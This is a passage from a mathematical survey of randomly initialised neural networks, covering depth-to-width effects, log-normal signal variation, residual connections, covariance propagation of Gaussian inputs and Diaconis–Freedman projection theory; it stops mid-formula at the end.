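None of these rates determines how wide a network of a given depth must be, because their constants depend on the depth in ways the proofs don't specify. Celli worked out the dependence, allowing non-Gaussian weights and any activation function with a bounded slope. The Gaussian limit still holds when depth and width grow together, if L stays below about (½ log₂ n)^(1/3). For a width of one million this expression is about 2.2, so the guarantee is very weak. For ReLU at critical initialisation with Gaussian weights and one input, Celli's bound improves to order √(L/n), which goes to zero whenever the width grows faster than the depth.

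### The ReLU calculation

For ReLU we can calculate the variation directly. Take Kaiming initialisation with no biases, and let S be the variance of the pre-activations in some layer, given the layers before it. These pre-activations are √S·gⱼ, where the gⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. Because ReLU(√S·g) = √S·ReLU(g), the variance in the next layer is S times

R = (2/n) Σⱼ ReLU(gⱼ)².

The average of ReLU(g)² is 1/2, so R has mean 1. The average of ReLU(g)⁴ is 3/2, so the variance of ReLU(g)² is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. The variances of the n independent terms add, so R has variance (2/n)² × n × 5/4 = 5/n.

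Each layer draws new weights, so the factors R are independent and their second moments multiply. After L hidden layers,

E(S²) / E(S)² = (1 + 5/n)^L.

For n = 256, this is 1.08 at 4 layers and 1.86 at 32. Subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of S, so its relative standard deviation is 28% at 4 layers and 93% at 32. With one hidden layer, the fourth cumulant of the output is 3 × 5/n = 15/n times its squared variance, the same ratio as in the small network at the start.

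This variation is between networks, for one fixed input. The infinite-width recursion exactly predicts the average of S over draws at every width and depth, but it doesn't predict how far S in an individual network will be from that average.

For small L/n, the relative variance of S is about 5L/n, so keeping its relative standard deviation at 10% requires a width about 500 times the depth, or 16,000 neurons per layer for a 32-layer network. A relative standard deviation of 32% requires a width only about 50 times the depth.

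If the layers have different widths, L/n becomes the sum of 1/n over the layers. One bottleneck layer of 10 neurons therefore causes about as much variation as 100 layers of 1,000 neurons each.

Wu and colleagues note that nearly all the literature on wide random networks concerns the average over weights with the inputs fixed. The error in estimating a single network's average over inputs follows a different law, which involves L/n raised to a power.

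### When depth and width grow together

The logarithm of S is a sum of L independent terms, one for each factor R, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian in a deep network. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) proved that as L and n go to infinity with a fixed ratio, the change in log S from its starting value approaches a Gaussian with variance β = 5L/n and mean −β/2. S is then log-normal, with a long upper tail. The result holds for a wide class of weight distributions, and the choice of distribution affects it only through the fourth moment of the first layer's weights.

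The output is a Gaussian multiplied by the square root of this log-normal variable. It becomes Gaussian only if L/n goes to zero, however large n is. The mean of −β/2 also implies that the typical network has a smaller signal than the average one. For n = 256, with S starting at 1:

| Hidden layers | Second moment of S | Median of S | Networks with S above its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 44% |
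| 32 | 1.86 | 0.73 | 35% |
| 128 | 12 | 0.29 | 21% |
| 256 | 141 | 0.08 | 13% |

At 256 layers the average is still exactly 1, but only because a minority of networks have very large signals. Someone who sampled a few 256-layer networks would probably conclude that the signal was dying out.

The order of the two limits therefore matters. If the width goes to infinity first, every R becomes 1 and S never changes. If the width is fixed and the depth goes to infinity, S shrinks to zero in almost every network, because the average logarithm of a random factor with mean 1 is negative.

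*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* measures a network's effective depth by L/n, the ratio of its depth to its width. A network with L/n close to zero behaves like the infinite-width limit, however many layers it has. When L/n is small but positive, adding the first correction in 1/n to that limit describes the network accurately. When L/n is large, the correction is no longer small and the expansion stops being useful.

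Networks with a large L/n can still be trained. Hayou and colleagues successfully trained 200-layer ReLU networks on MNIST in which β was about 3.3 and the median of S was about a fifth of its mean. Much of the variation is in the overall scale of the signal, which training may be able to correct.

### Other activation functions, and gradients

Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, derived a recursion for the variation that holds for general activation functions. To leading order in 1/n,

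Var(S) in the next layer = (σ_w⁴/n) Var[φ(√q Z)²] + χ∥² Var(S),

where q is the infinite-width variance and χ∥ is the slope of the variance recursion, the amount by which a small change in q in one layer alters q in the next. The first term is new variation from the current layer, and the second is what survives from earlier layers. For ReLU, χ∥ is 1, nothing is forgotten, and the variation grows in proportion to L/n.

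In a tanh network with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, the relative variance also grows in proportion to L/n, but more slowly. Hanin found ⅔ L/n, against 5L/n for ReLU. Each layer adds only about 2/n because the network is almost linear, and tanh also undoes part of the accumulated variation by shrinking large signals proportionally more than small ones.

On the rest of tanh's critical line, this shrinking is strong enough to stop the build-up. For the critical network of the previous section, with σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05, χ∥ is about 0.52, and Hanin's recursion gives a relative variance that levels off at about 0.9/n as depth increases. The L/n law for the size of a signal therefore holds for ReLU-like networks and at the end of the tanh line, but not for every network with χ₁ = 1. Variation in the distance between two nearly identical signals still accumulates on the whole critical line, because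 each layer multiplies the squared distance by a random factor with mean close to 1.

Gradients also vary from one random network to another. The mean squared gradient stays constant at critical initialisation, but it is an average over networks, and gradients can vanish or explode in individual deep, narrow networks even when χ₁ is exactly 1. Hanin and Nica's log-normal law also describes how strongly a ReLU network's output responds to a small change in its input, again with β = 5L/n. For networks with tanh-like activation functions and no biases, Hanin proved that the relative variance of the gradients with respect to the first layer's weights grows in proportion to L/n.

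Hanin conjectured that every critical network has a limiting distribution when L and n grow in proportion, and that this distribution depends only on L/n and the type of activation function. Here "critical" requires both χ∥ and χ₁ to be 1.

### Residual connections

Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, studied ReLU networks with skip connections, also called residual networks. Each layer computes

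zˡ = α zˡ⁻¹ + λ √(2/n) Wˡ ReLU(zˡ⁻¹),

where the entries of Wˡ are standard Gaussians. The average squared length stays constant if α² + λ² = 1. The output is again a Gaussian multiplied by a log-normal factor, and one part of the variance of log S is

(5λ⁴ + 4α²λ²) L/n.

When α = 0, this is 5L/n, the value for a plain network. Weighting the two branches equally (α² = λ² = ½) reduces it to 2.25L/n, less than half as much.

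The second part arises because a skip connection makes the signal in one layer resemble the signal in the next. If ReLU happens to remove less than half of the signal in one layer, it probably does so in the following layers too, and the deviations reinforce each other. For a deep network with equal branches, the formula that Li and colleagues give for this effect adds about 3.2L/n. This brings the total to 5.4L/n, slightly more than without skip connections.

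Their theorem for these networks depends on a conjecture, supported by simulations, about the direction of the signal in each layer. In networks with 100 neurons per layer, the infinite-width prediction was already noticeably wrong at 10 layers, while the log-normal prediction matched well. They also proposed a variant that flips the sign of the input to a random half of the ReLUs. This removes the reinforcement and leaves 2.25L/n, a result that does not rely on the conjecture.

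The branches need not be equal, and the size of λ matters more than the presence of a skip connection. If α = 1 and λ² = 1/L, each layer changes the signal only slightly. The first part of the variance is then about 4/n in total, and the second is at most 3/n. Neither grows with depth, so a network with a thousand layers needs hardly more width than one with ten.

This explains why the order of the limits stops mattering in such networks. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proved that, with suitably scaled branches, the covariance between two inputs' signals has the same limit whether width or depth goes to infinity first. The proof covers only the covariance at initialisation. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) studies training in networks that have no activation function and whose branches are scaled by 1/√L.

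### Normalisation and orthogonal weights

Normalisation removes the variation in signal size if it rescales each layer's outputs so that their mean square is exactly 1. S then equals σ_w² + σ_b² in every draw, so for one input the next layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian at any width and depth. The scalar product of two inputs' signals still varies between draws, and so does their similarity. This argument does not apply to batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using its values on a batch of inputs.

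Orthogonal weights remove part of the variation. A random orthogonal matrix rotates a vector without changing its length, so the signal keeps its length in a network with no activation function. Gaussian weights would add a relative variance of 2/n per layer.

With ReLU, the variance of 5/n per layer has two sources. The Gaussian matrix contributes 2/n because it stretches some vectors more than others, and ReLU contributes 3/n because it does not always remove exactly half of the squared length. Orthogonal weights eliminate only the matrix's contribution. The pre-activation vector then points in a uniformly random direction, and the variance per layer is exactly 3/(n+2). For 32 layers of 256 neurons, the second moment of S falls from 1.86 to 1.45. A ReLU network with orthogonal weights therefore needs about three fifths of the width that Gaussian weights require for the same variation, but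 its width must still grow in proportion to its depth.

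## Passing a mean and covariance through one fixed network

Covariance propagation keeps the weights of one network fixed, whereas the recursions for variance and correlation average over the weights. It passes the mean and covariance of a Gaussian input through the network layer by layer to estimate the output's mean and covariance without sampling inputs.

Frey and Hinton (1999) published the mean and variance of a ReLU with Gaussian input. Gast and Roth (2018) passed means and variances through whole networks but left out the covariances between neurons, which had no general formula. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) found a series for these covariances in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, and Kuang and Lin (2026) derived exact formulas for several activation functions, including ReLU.

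### The steps for one layer

Suppose a layer's input y has mean μ and covariance Σ. The pre-activations z = Wy + b then have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. These formulas are exact for any distribution of y with that mean and covariance.

The activation function is harder to handle because the average of φ(z) depends on the whole distribution of z. Covariance propagation assumes that z is jointly Gaussian, which is exact in the first layer and approximate in later ones. Wright and colleagues loosely justify this assumption with the central limit theorem, but width alone does not guarantee that z is Gaussian, as in the earlier example with one input coordinate.

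Now take one ReLU neuron whose pre-activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Two integrals give

E(y) = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ p(μ/σ),

E(y²) = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ p(μ/σ).

Here p(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the standard bell curve and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t, so Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that the neuron is on. The output variance is E(y²) − E(y)². For σ = 1:

| Pre-activation mean μ | Output mean | Output variance |
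|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.068 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.751 |

The last step in each layer is to compute the covariance between each pair of outputs. The new mean and covariance become the μ and Σ of the next layer. A linear readout at the end needs only the first step, which is exact.

### The covariance between two neurons

For jointly Gaussian z₁ and z₂, Wright and colleagues proved that

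Cov(φ(z₁), φ(z₂)) = Σₖ (1/k!) hₖ(1) hₖ(2) Cov(z₁, z₂)ᵏ,  k = 1, 2, 3, …

where hₖ(i) is the kth derivative of neuron i's mean output with respect to the mean of its pre-activation. These derivatives are Hermite coefficients. When the pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1, hₖ is k! times the coefficient aₖ in the expansion of φ that gave the correlation map, and the series is the same one without its constant term. In general each neuron has its own expansion, because each has its own mean and variance.

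For ReLU, h₁ = Φ(μ/σ) and h₂ = p(μ/σ)/σ. The first term of the series is therefore the covariance of the pre-activations multiplied by both neurons' separate probabilities of being on. With the means and variances fixed, the exact output covariance increases with Cov(z₁, z₂) at a rate equal to the probability that both neurons are on. The first term replaces this probability with the product of the two separate probabilities, as if the neurons were independent, and the later terms correct the error.

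Take two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Each output has mean 0.399. Since h₁ = 0.5, the first term of the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Since h₂ = 0.399, the second is ½ × 0.399² × 0.5² = 0.020. The exact value follows from the formula for the ReLU correlation map, and for correlation ρ it is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1] / (2π).

| Correlation ρ | One term | Two terms | Exact covariance |
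|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.01563 | 0.01594 | 0.01594 |
| 1/2 | 0.1250 | 0.1449 | 0.1453 |
| 1 (a neuron with itself) | 0.250 | 0.330 | 0.341 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the one-term approximation is 14% too low. Wright and colleagues computed the error at this correlation for all pairs of means between −5 and 5. The largest one-term error was 0.0203, which occurs when both means are zero, as in the example. With four terms, the largest error was 0.0004. An earlier approximation designed for ReLU was wrong by up to 0.116.

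The covariance affects the output's variance even in a tiny network. In the network with two hidden neurons described earlier, the pre-activations have variances 1 and 1.69 and covariance −0.32. The ReLU outputs then have covariance −0.074, which gives the network's output a variance of 0.56. Setting the covariance to zero would leave the output's mean at 0.14 but reduce its variance to 0.48.

These figures are exact, because the network has only one hidden layer and its input is Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact output mean and variance for any ReLU network of this kind. In a deeper network, an error in one layer's variance also causes errors in the next layer's means, because a ReLU's mean output depends on σ.

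The covariance between one neuron's output and another neuron's pre-activation is just h₁(1) Cov(z₁, z₂), with no further terms. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) proves the general version, for the covariance between a layer's inputs and outputs. It requires only that the mean output vary smoothly with μ, so the activation function itself can have kinks or jumps. A layer with a skip connection needs this formula because it adds its input to its output.

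### What a wide layer allows one to leave out

Two neurons in a random layer of large width n typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. For this case, the table shows a one-term error of only 2%. The first term is of order 1/√n and the second is of order 1/n, so the series becomes more accurate as the width grows.

The variances do not benefit in the same way, because a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1. Using one term of the series gives a ReLU's variance as 0.25 instead of 0.341, at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the variances exactly and use one term for the covariances between different neurons. When they used the truncated series for the variances as well, the error in the estimated mean output stopped shrinking as the width grew. Their analysis shows that computing the other covariances exactly would hardly improve the estimate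 in a wide random network. In a trained network the neurons may be more strongly correlated, and the extra terms could then matter.

A faster version, which Wu and colleagues call mean propagation, drops the covariances and tracks only the n means and a single number v, the average variance of the layer's outputs. The variance of pre-activation i is then approximately v Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ². The one-neuron formulas give each neuron's new mean and variance, and the average of the new variances is the next v. Each layer takes about n² operations, the same as running one input through it, while computing the full covariance matrix takes about n³.

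Mean propagation works because the weights have random signs. In the variance of a pre-activation, the covariance between neurons i and j is multiplied by two different weights, so these terms largely cancel and their sum is only about 1/√n of the total. The average variance v is essential, however, because a ReLU with a zero-mean pre-activation has an output mean of 0.40σ, and a wrong σ would shift the means of a whole layer.

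In ReLU networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues found that the mean squared error of the estimated output fell as 1/n for mean propagation and as 1/n² for covariance propagation. They proved the same rates for polynomial activation functions. Covariance propagation takes about as much computation as running n sampled inputs through the network, and averaging those n outputs gives a mean squared error of about 1/n times the output's variance.

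Covariances that are individually small can together have a large effect on other quantities. The effective dimension of a set of signals is the squared trace of their covariance matrix divided by the trace of the squared matrix, and it measures how many directions the signals vary in substantially. For n independent inputs with equal variances, it is n. Multiplying them by a random n-by-n Gaussian matrix reduces it to about n/2, even though a typical correlation is only about 1/√n, because there are about n² covariances and their squares add up to about as much as the squares of the variances. A method that kept only the variances would still give an effective dimension of about n.

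In *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, Huang (2018) used covariance propagation to calculate how the effective dimension changes through random tanh networks with weakly correlated Gaussian inputs. The effective dimension fell from layer to layer at every width he tried, and simulations with 100,000 samples agreed closely with the calculation.

### How the two averages are related

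The mean output differs from one network to another, but its typical size follows from the mean-field recursion. Let z(x) be a pre-activation in one fixed network, and let m be its average over inputs. If x and x′ are two independent random inputs, then m² is the average of z(x) z(x′) over both of them. Averaging over the weights as well, and changing the order of the averages, gives

average over weights of m² = average over x and x′ of [average over weights of z(x) z(x′)].

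The quantity in brackets is the mean-field covariance of two fixed inputs, which is qc when both have variance q and correlation c. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, used this identity to study behaviour within a single network. The identity holds at any width and for any input distribution with finite variance, because changing the order of the averages involves no approximation; only the formula for the bracketed quantity requires a wide network.

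Independent Gaussian inputs with many coordinates have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. Almost every pair therefore follows the correlation map from c = 0. The variance q then splits into two parts. The first, qc, is the mean square of m over networks. The second, q(1 − c), is the average variance over inputs within a fixed network. The ratio of squared mean to variance is

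c / (1 − c).

With Kaiming initialisation and one hidden ReLU layer, the output has q = 2 and c = 0.318, so its mean typically has size √(2 × 0.318) ≈ 0.8, as in the small network. For tanh without biases, c stays at 0 and the mean given by the identity is zero, as it must be by symmetry.

In a deep ReLU network, c approaches 1 with depth, so the ratio grows. It is 0.47 for the second layer's pre-activations, 2.1 for the fifth, about 7 for the eleventh and about 80 for the fifty-first. At a ratio of 80, a neuron's mean is typically nine times its standard deviation over inputs, and only about 9% of neurons have a mean within one standard deviation of zero. The others are either on for nearly every input, and so act as linear units, or off for nearly every input. Kaiming initialisation keeps q constant at every layer, but by the fifty-first almost all of q is variation between networks.

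Luther and Seung checked the ratio in random 50-layer networks with 30 to 3,000 neurons per layer. The measured ratio was below the prediction and approached it as the width grew.

They also considered batch normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's batch mean before rescaling. This stops the means from dominating but makes the gradients explode. In a wide ReLU network, the mean squared gradient should grow by a factor of 1.47 per layer as it propagates backward, and simulations gave almost exactly this rate. The shifted ReLU has the same factor because it also removes the mean and then rescales what is left.

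The identity gives the typical size of the means but not the mean of a particular output, which still requires covariance propagation or sampling.

### Other ways to propagate a Gaussian input

Linearisation replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input. The estimated mean is the network's output at that input, and the estimated covariance is JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the input covariance and J is the network's Jacobian at the mean input. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) extends this to networks whose weights are also uncertain by adding to the covariance one term for the weights' uncertainty and two for their covariance with the input.

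The tangent is a good approximation when the input varies little. But a ReLU network without biases maps zero to zero, so for zero-mean inputs linearisation estimates every mean output as zero, including the mean of 0.14 in the small network. Kuang and Lin give a simpler example of linearisation failing, in which the network computes sin(x) for a Gaussian x with mean zero. The linearised variance equals the variance of x, however large, while the true variance never exceeds ½.

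The unscented transform runs the network on 2d + 1 chosen points, where d is the input dimension, and needs no derivatives. The weighted mean and covariance of these points match those of the real input. For a one-dimensional input with mean zero, the points are 0, α and −α for some α. These three points give the exact mean of any quadratic function. However, the transform gives the same result for a sine wave that is zero at all three points as for the constant function 0.

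A third approach, the diagonal method, keeps each neuron's variance but sets the covariances between neurons to zero. Kuang and Lin's counterexample copies one standard Gaussian input to m hidden neurons and outputs their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. The diagonal method treats the copies as uncorrelated and gives a variance of 1/m, which is 100 times too small with 100 neurons. The error grows with width here because the readout weights all have the same sign, so the covariances add up instead of cancelling.

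Covariance propagation gets all these examples right if its formulas for the activation function are exact. Kuang and Lin derived such formulas for ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), sine, a step function and the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For neurons with arbitrary means, the ReLU formula includes the probability that two correlated Gaussian variables are both positive, which they compute with a ten-point numerical integral. They note that Bengt Muthén derived the ReLU moments in 1990, in work on censored data. The method does not yet cover the attention layers of transformers, whose weights depend on many scores at once.

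### How accurate it is in practice

Kuang and Lin compared the methods on 36 networks, each with three inputs and one output. Half had five hidden layers of 400 neurons, and half had twenty layers of 100. Some kept their random initial weights, while others were trained to fit ten random examples. Each network was tested with Gaussian inputs at three variances, 0.01, 1 and 100, giving 108 cases. For each case, they computed the true output mean and variance from about 1.3 million quasi-random inputs.

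The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Gaussian with the true mean and variance and the one that each method predicted. This divergence is zero when the two are the same. For the largest input variance, the median ratio of another method's divergence to that of exact covariance propagation was

- 33 for the original unscented transform,
- 340 for linearisation,
- 2,000 for a later unscented transform, whose points lie much closer to the mean.

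At the smallest variance, where linearisation should be most accurate, covariance propagation still had the lower divergence in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result. Four of the 36 networks used step functions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so linearisation predicts no variation in their output. The diagonal method often predicted too little variance, as expected from the copied neurons.

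With only three inputs, all the neurons in a layer depend on the same three random numbers, so this was a hard test for the Gaussian assumption. However, the score covers only the mean and variance, so a method can do well even if the true output is far from Gaussian.

Wright and colleagues tested their series on random ReLU networks with 100 inputs and 100 neurons per layer. In four-layer networks, the variance estimated from 75,000 samples was on average 1.0% above the calculated variance. In eight-layer networks, it was 1.6% above. They also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and added Gaussian noise to single images. The calculated variances of the network's ten outputs were on average within 1% of the sampled variances.

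More accurate covariances do not always help in an application. The method can be used to train Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. When Wright and colleagues trained small ones on nine data sets, their series gave only modestly better results than the cruder 2019 approximation, and slightly worse results on one data set. Kuang and Lin suggest that this is because training can adjust the weights to compensate for a systematic error in the propagation.

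### An error bound, and a case where it does not apply

Kuang and Lin proved an error bound for smooth activation functions and inputs with a small standard deviation ε. They measured error as the difference between the predicted and true averages of smooth functions of the output. After one layer, this error is of order ε⁴ for exact covariance propagation and generally of order ε² for linearisation, so halving ε reduces the first by a factor of about 16 and the second by about 4.

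A sine neuron shows where linearisation loses accuracy. If its input is Gaussian with mean μ and variance ε², its mean output is e^(−ε²/2) sin μ. Linearisation gives sin μ, which is wrong by about ½ε² sin μ. Covariance propagation matches the mean and covariance exactly, so its first error comes from ignoring skewness. A Gaussian input has no skewness, and the curvature of the activation function creates it only at order ε⁴.

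In a deep network, each layer adds a new error of order ε⁴ and multiplies the error from earlier layers by a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights and on the first four derivatives of φ. The total error remains of order ε⁴ at any fixed depth, but the product of these factors can grow exponentially with depth. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from the tests and the rates in width.

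The bound also allows large errors when the input varies widely. Kuang and Lin constructed an example with a single hidden unit that outputs 2 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network outputs α if the unit's value is at least 3, and 0 otherwise, so its true output is always 0. For a standard Gaussian x, the unit's value has mean 1 and variance 1. Covariance propagation treats this value as Gaussian, which would put it above 3 with a probability of 2.3%. It therefore predicts a mean output of 0.023α, and this error grows without limit as α increases.

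A better formula for the activation function would not fix this, because the hidden unit's mean and variance are already exact. Distinguishing the two-valued unit from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance requires higher cumulants, such as the fourth, which is −2 for this unit and 0 for a Gaussian.

The Gaussian approximation can fail in the same way for ReLU networks. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute −|x|, which is never positive, so a ReLU that takes it as input in the next layer is always off. For a standard Gaussian x, −|x| has mean −0.80 and standard deviation 0.60, and the one-neuron formula gives the ReLU a mean output of 0.026 instead of zero. That absolute error is small, but the error in estimating how often the neuron turns on would be serious, because a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation is positive 9% of the time.

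## When an input distribution's mean and covariance are enough

Covariance propagation starts from a Gaussian input, but images and word counts are not Gaussian. Replacing their distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance preserves some statistics of a random network and changes others. For typical outputs, the accuracy of this replacement depends mostly on how much the inputs vary in norm and how close different inputs are to orthogonal. Unless stated otherwise, the averages below are over inputs, with one draw of untrained weights held fixed.

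### What is exact for any distribution

If the input to a linear layer has mean μ and covariance Σ, the output has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, whether or not the input is Gaussian. Replacing the input with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance therefore preserves the mean and covariance of the first layer's pre-activations. In a network with no activation functions, it also preserves the mean and covariance of the network's output.

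The mean and variance of a pre-activation can also be enough to determine a neuron's mean output when the activation function is nonlinear. If a neuron computes z + αz² and its pre-activation z has mean m and variance v, its mean output is m + α(m² + v), whatever the distribution of z. Fischer and colleagues point out that the variance of the output, however, also depends on the third and fourth cumulants of z.

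For a ReLU network with Kaiming initialisation and no biases, the squared output for each input x, averaged over weights, is 2|x|²/d at any width and depth. If we also average over inputs, the result depends only on their mean squared length, which μ and Σ determine. The mean output of one particular ReLU network may depend on more than μ and Σ.

### The Diaconis–Freedman theorem

A first-layer neuron without a bias computes the projection z = w·x. This projection is Gaussian for every weight vector w only if x is Gaussian. But in a random network the weights are random, so it is enough for most projections to be close to Gaussian.

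Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, found conditions for this. They were interested in exploratory statistics, where people search for revealing low-dimensional views of a data set. Let the entries of w be independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and let x and x′ be two independent inputs from the same distribution. As d grows, z approaches a standard Gaussian for nearly every w if

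|x|²/d is close to 1 and x·x′/d is close to 0,

in both cases with high probability. So nearly all inputs must have about the same length, and nearly all pairs must be almost orthogonal. The coordinates need not be independent, and none of them has to look Gaussian.

The proof swaps the averages over inputs and weights, as in the calculation of the typical size of a network's mean output. For a bounded, continuous function f, let A(w) be the average of f(w·x) over inputs. Then A(w)² is the average of f(w·x) f(w·x′) over independent pairs of inputs. For a fixed pair, w·x and w·x′ are jointly Gaussian over random w, with variances |x|²/d and |x′|²/d and covariance x·x′/d. Under the two conditions, they are nearly independent standard Gaussians. The average of A² over weights is therefore close to the square of the average of A, so A varies little with w, and for almost every neuron it is close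 to the value that a Gaussian input would give.

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that the conditions are also necessary for most projections to approach the same standard Gaussian. They also showed that if the overlaps x·x′/d vanish but the lengths vary, the projections approach a scale mixture, in which z is Gaussian with a random variance distributed as |x|²/d.

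The argument extends to whole networks. Let g be a Gaussian input with the same mean and covariance as x, and let D be the difference between one network's mean outputs on x and on g. The average of D² over weights is

M(x, x′) − 2M(x, g) + M(g, g′),

where M(a, b) is the product of the outputs at two independent inputs a and b, averaged over weights and inputs. If the first-layer weights are Gaussian, the average over weights depends on a and b only through their lengths and their scalar product, at any width and depth. When x and g both meet the two conditions, all three kinds of pair have nearly the same lengths and overlaps, so the terms cancel.

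If all inputs have the same length, M can be written as a power series in the overlap. Matching the covariance as well as the mean improves the approximation because it makes both the average overlap and the average squared overlap the same for the three kinds of pair. Any remaining difference comes from cubic and higher terms.

*Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) gives a similar condition for another statistic of deep random networks, the eigenvalues of the matrix of scalar products between the last hidden layer's outputs for different inputs. It assumes that the widths grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and that the activation functions are smooth and have mean zero under a Gaussian. If the inputs have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal, the overall distribution of these eigenvalues depends on the data only through the eigenvalues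 of the inputs' own matrix of scalar products. Some mixtures of clusters meet this condition, as do inputs that are well-behaved functions of many independent variables.

### Overlaps and effective dimension

For inputs with mean zero, the average of (x·x′)² is the trace of Σ². The average squared length is the trace of Σ. The typical overlap, as a fraction of the squared length, is therefore

√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ = 1/√(effective dimension).

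Two inputs typically have a cosine of about 0.03 when the effective dimension is 1,000, and 0.5 when it is 4. This cosine depends on the effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, a 1,000-dimensional input has an effective dimension of only about 4 if one direction carries half the variance and the rest is spread evenly.

The effective dimension also gives a benchmark for the lengths. A zero-mean Gaussian has Var(|x|²) = 2 tr Σ², so its squared length has a relative standard deviation of √(2/effective dimension). For any zero-mean input, the fourth cumulant of z, averaged over weight vectors, is exactly

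3 [Var(|x|²) − 2 tr Σ²] / d².

This is positive when the lengths vary more than a Gaussian's would, and negative when they vary less.

If the input coordinates are independent and their cumulants stay bounded, the order-k cumulant of z shrinks as d^(1−k/2). Hidden layers follow the same law, with width in place of the input dimension d. For example, if every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, κ₄(z) is about −6/d. A small fourth cumulant changes the mean output of a zero-mean, unit-variance ReLU neuron by a fraction of roughly −κ₄/24, which in this example is an increase of 2.5% at d = 10 and 0.03% at d = 784. The third cumulant has no first-order effect on this mean.

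Independence makes the mathematics easy, but few data sets have it. Koponen (2026), in *A concentration result for multilayer feedforward neural networks*, assumes it to prove that the output of a different kind of large network converges to a single number. The paper calls independence probably the most restrictive assumption in the theorem, because an input that satisfies it amounts to random noise. The Diaconis–Freedman conditions are much weaker.

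### How fast the projections become Gaussian

*Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) turned the theorem into error bounds for one projection, and *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) extended them to several projections at once. Reeves (2016), in *Conditional Central Limit Theorems for Gaussian Projections*, gave a bound for Gaussian weights that depends on the two quantities above, the relative spread of |x|² and the typical overlap. If both are of order 1/√d, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian, averaged over weights, is at most of order

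d^(−1/4) + k d^(−2/(k+4))

for k projections.

The constant is too large for this bound to be useful for estimating actual errors. With Reeves's constant of 40 and a million independent coordinates, the bound for a single projection of variance 1 is above 1, which is the squared distance for a neuron stuck at zero.

Reeves quotes a result of Meckes that, in general, k projections can be jointly Gaussian only for k up to about 2 ln d / ln ln d. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers, this limit is about 8, far fewer than the neurons in a typical layer. The vector of all first-layer pre-activations may therefore be far from Gaussian, even though each one is close. However, a neuron's mean output depends on only one projection, and the covariance of two neurons' outputs depends on only two.

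### A signed one-hot input

Let x be a d-dimensional vector with a single non-zero coordinate, at a uniformly random position, equal to √d or −√d with equal probability. Its mean is zero. Each coordinate has variance d × 1/d = 1, and two coordinates are never non-zero together, so the covariance is the identity. The distribution is still far from Gaussian. At d = 1,000, each coordinate is zero 99.9% of the time and has a fourth cumulant of 997, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

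Yet x satisfies both conditions. Its length is always √d, and two independent draws are orthogonal unless they share a position, which happens with probability 1/d.

If the non-zero coordinate is number i, the neuron receives z = ±√d wᵢ, where √d wᵢ is a standard Gaussian under the random initialisation. Once the weights are drawn, z has 2d equally likely values, which are d independent standard Gaussian draws and their negatives. At d = 1,000, a histogram of these values looks like a bell curve. This shape comes from the random initialisation, since the input only determines i and the sign.

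*A Concentration Theorem for Projections* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma, 2012) works through this example and shows that, for k projections, the share of inputs landing in any ball differs from the Gaussian share by at most about √(k ln d / d). The error in a ReLU neuron's mean output is smaller, typically 0.106/√d compared with a mean of 0.399, or 0.8% at d = 1,000. It comes from the rare pairs that have the same position.

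The distribution of the weights matters here because it makes z Gaussian. If each weight were +1/√d or −1/√d, z would always be +1 or −1, and the ReLU's mean output would be 0.5, which is 25% above its value for Gaussian z, however large d is. This is a reason to be especially careful with the first layer. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* proves its theorem for general weight distributions in later layers but keeps Gaussian weights in the first.

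### A Gaussian input with a random length

Let x = sg, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and s is a scalar, independent of g, that is 0 or √2 with equal probability. The mean of s² is 1, so x has mean zero and identity covariance, just as g does. But x is zero half the time and √2 times as long as g otherwise.

ReLU has the property that ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z) for any s ≥ 0, known as homogeneity. A matrix multiplication has it too. In a network with ReLU activations and no biases, every layer therefore passes the factor s straight through, and the output on sg is s times the output on g. Averaging over inputs gives

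mean output on x = E(s) × mean output on g,

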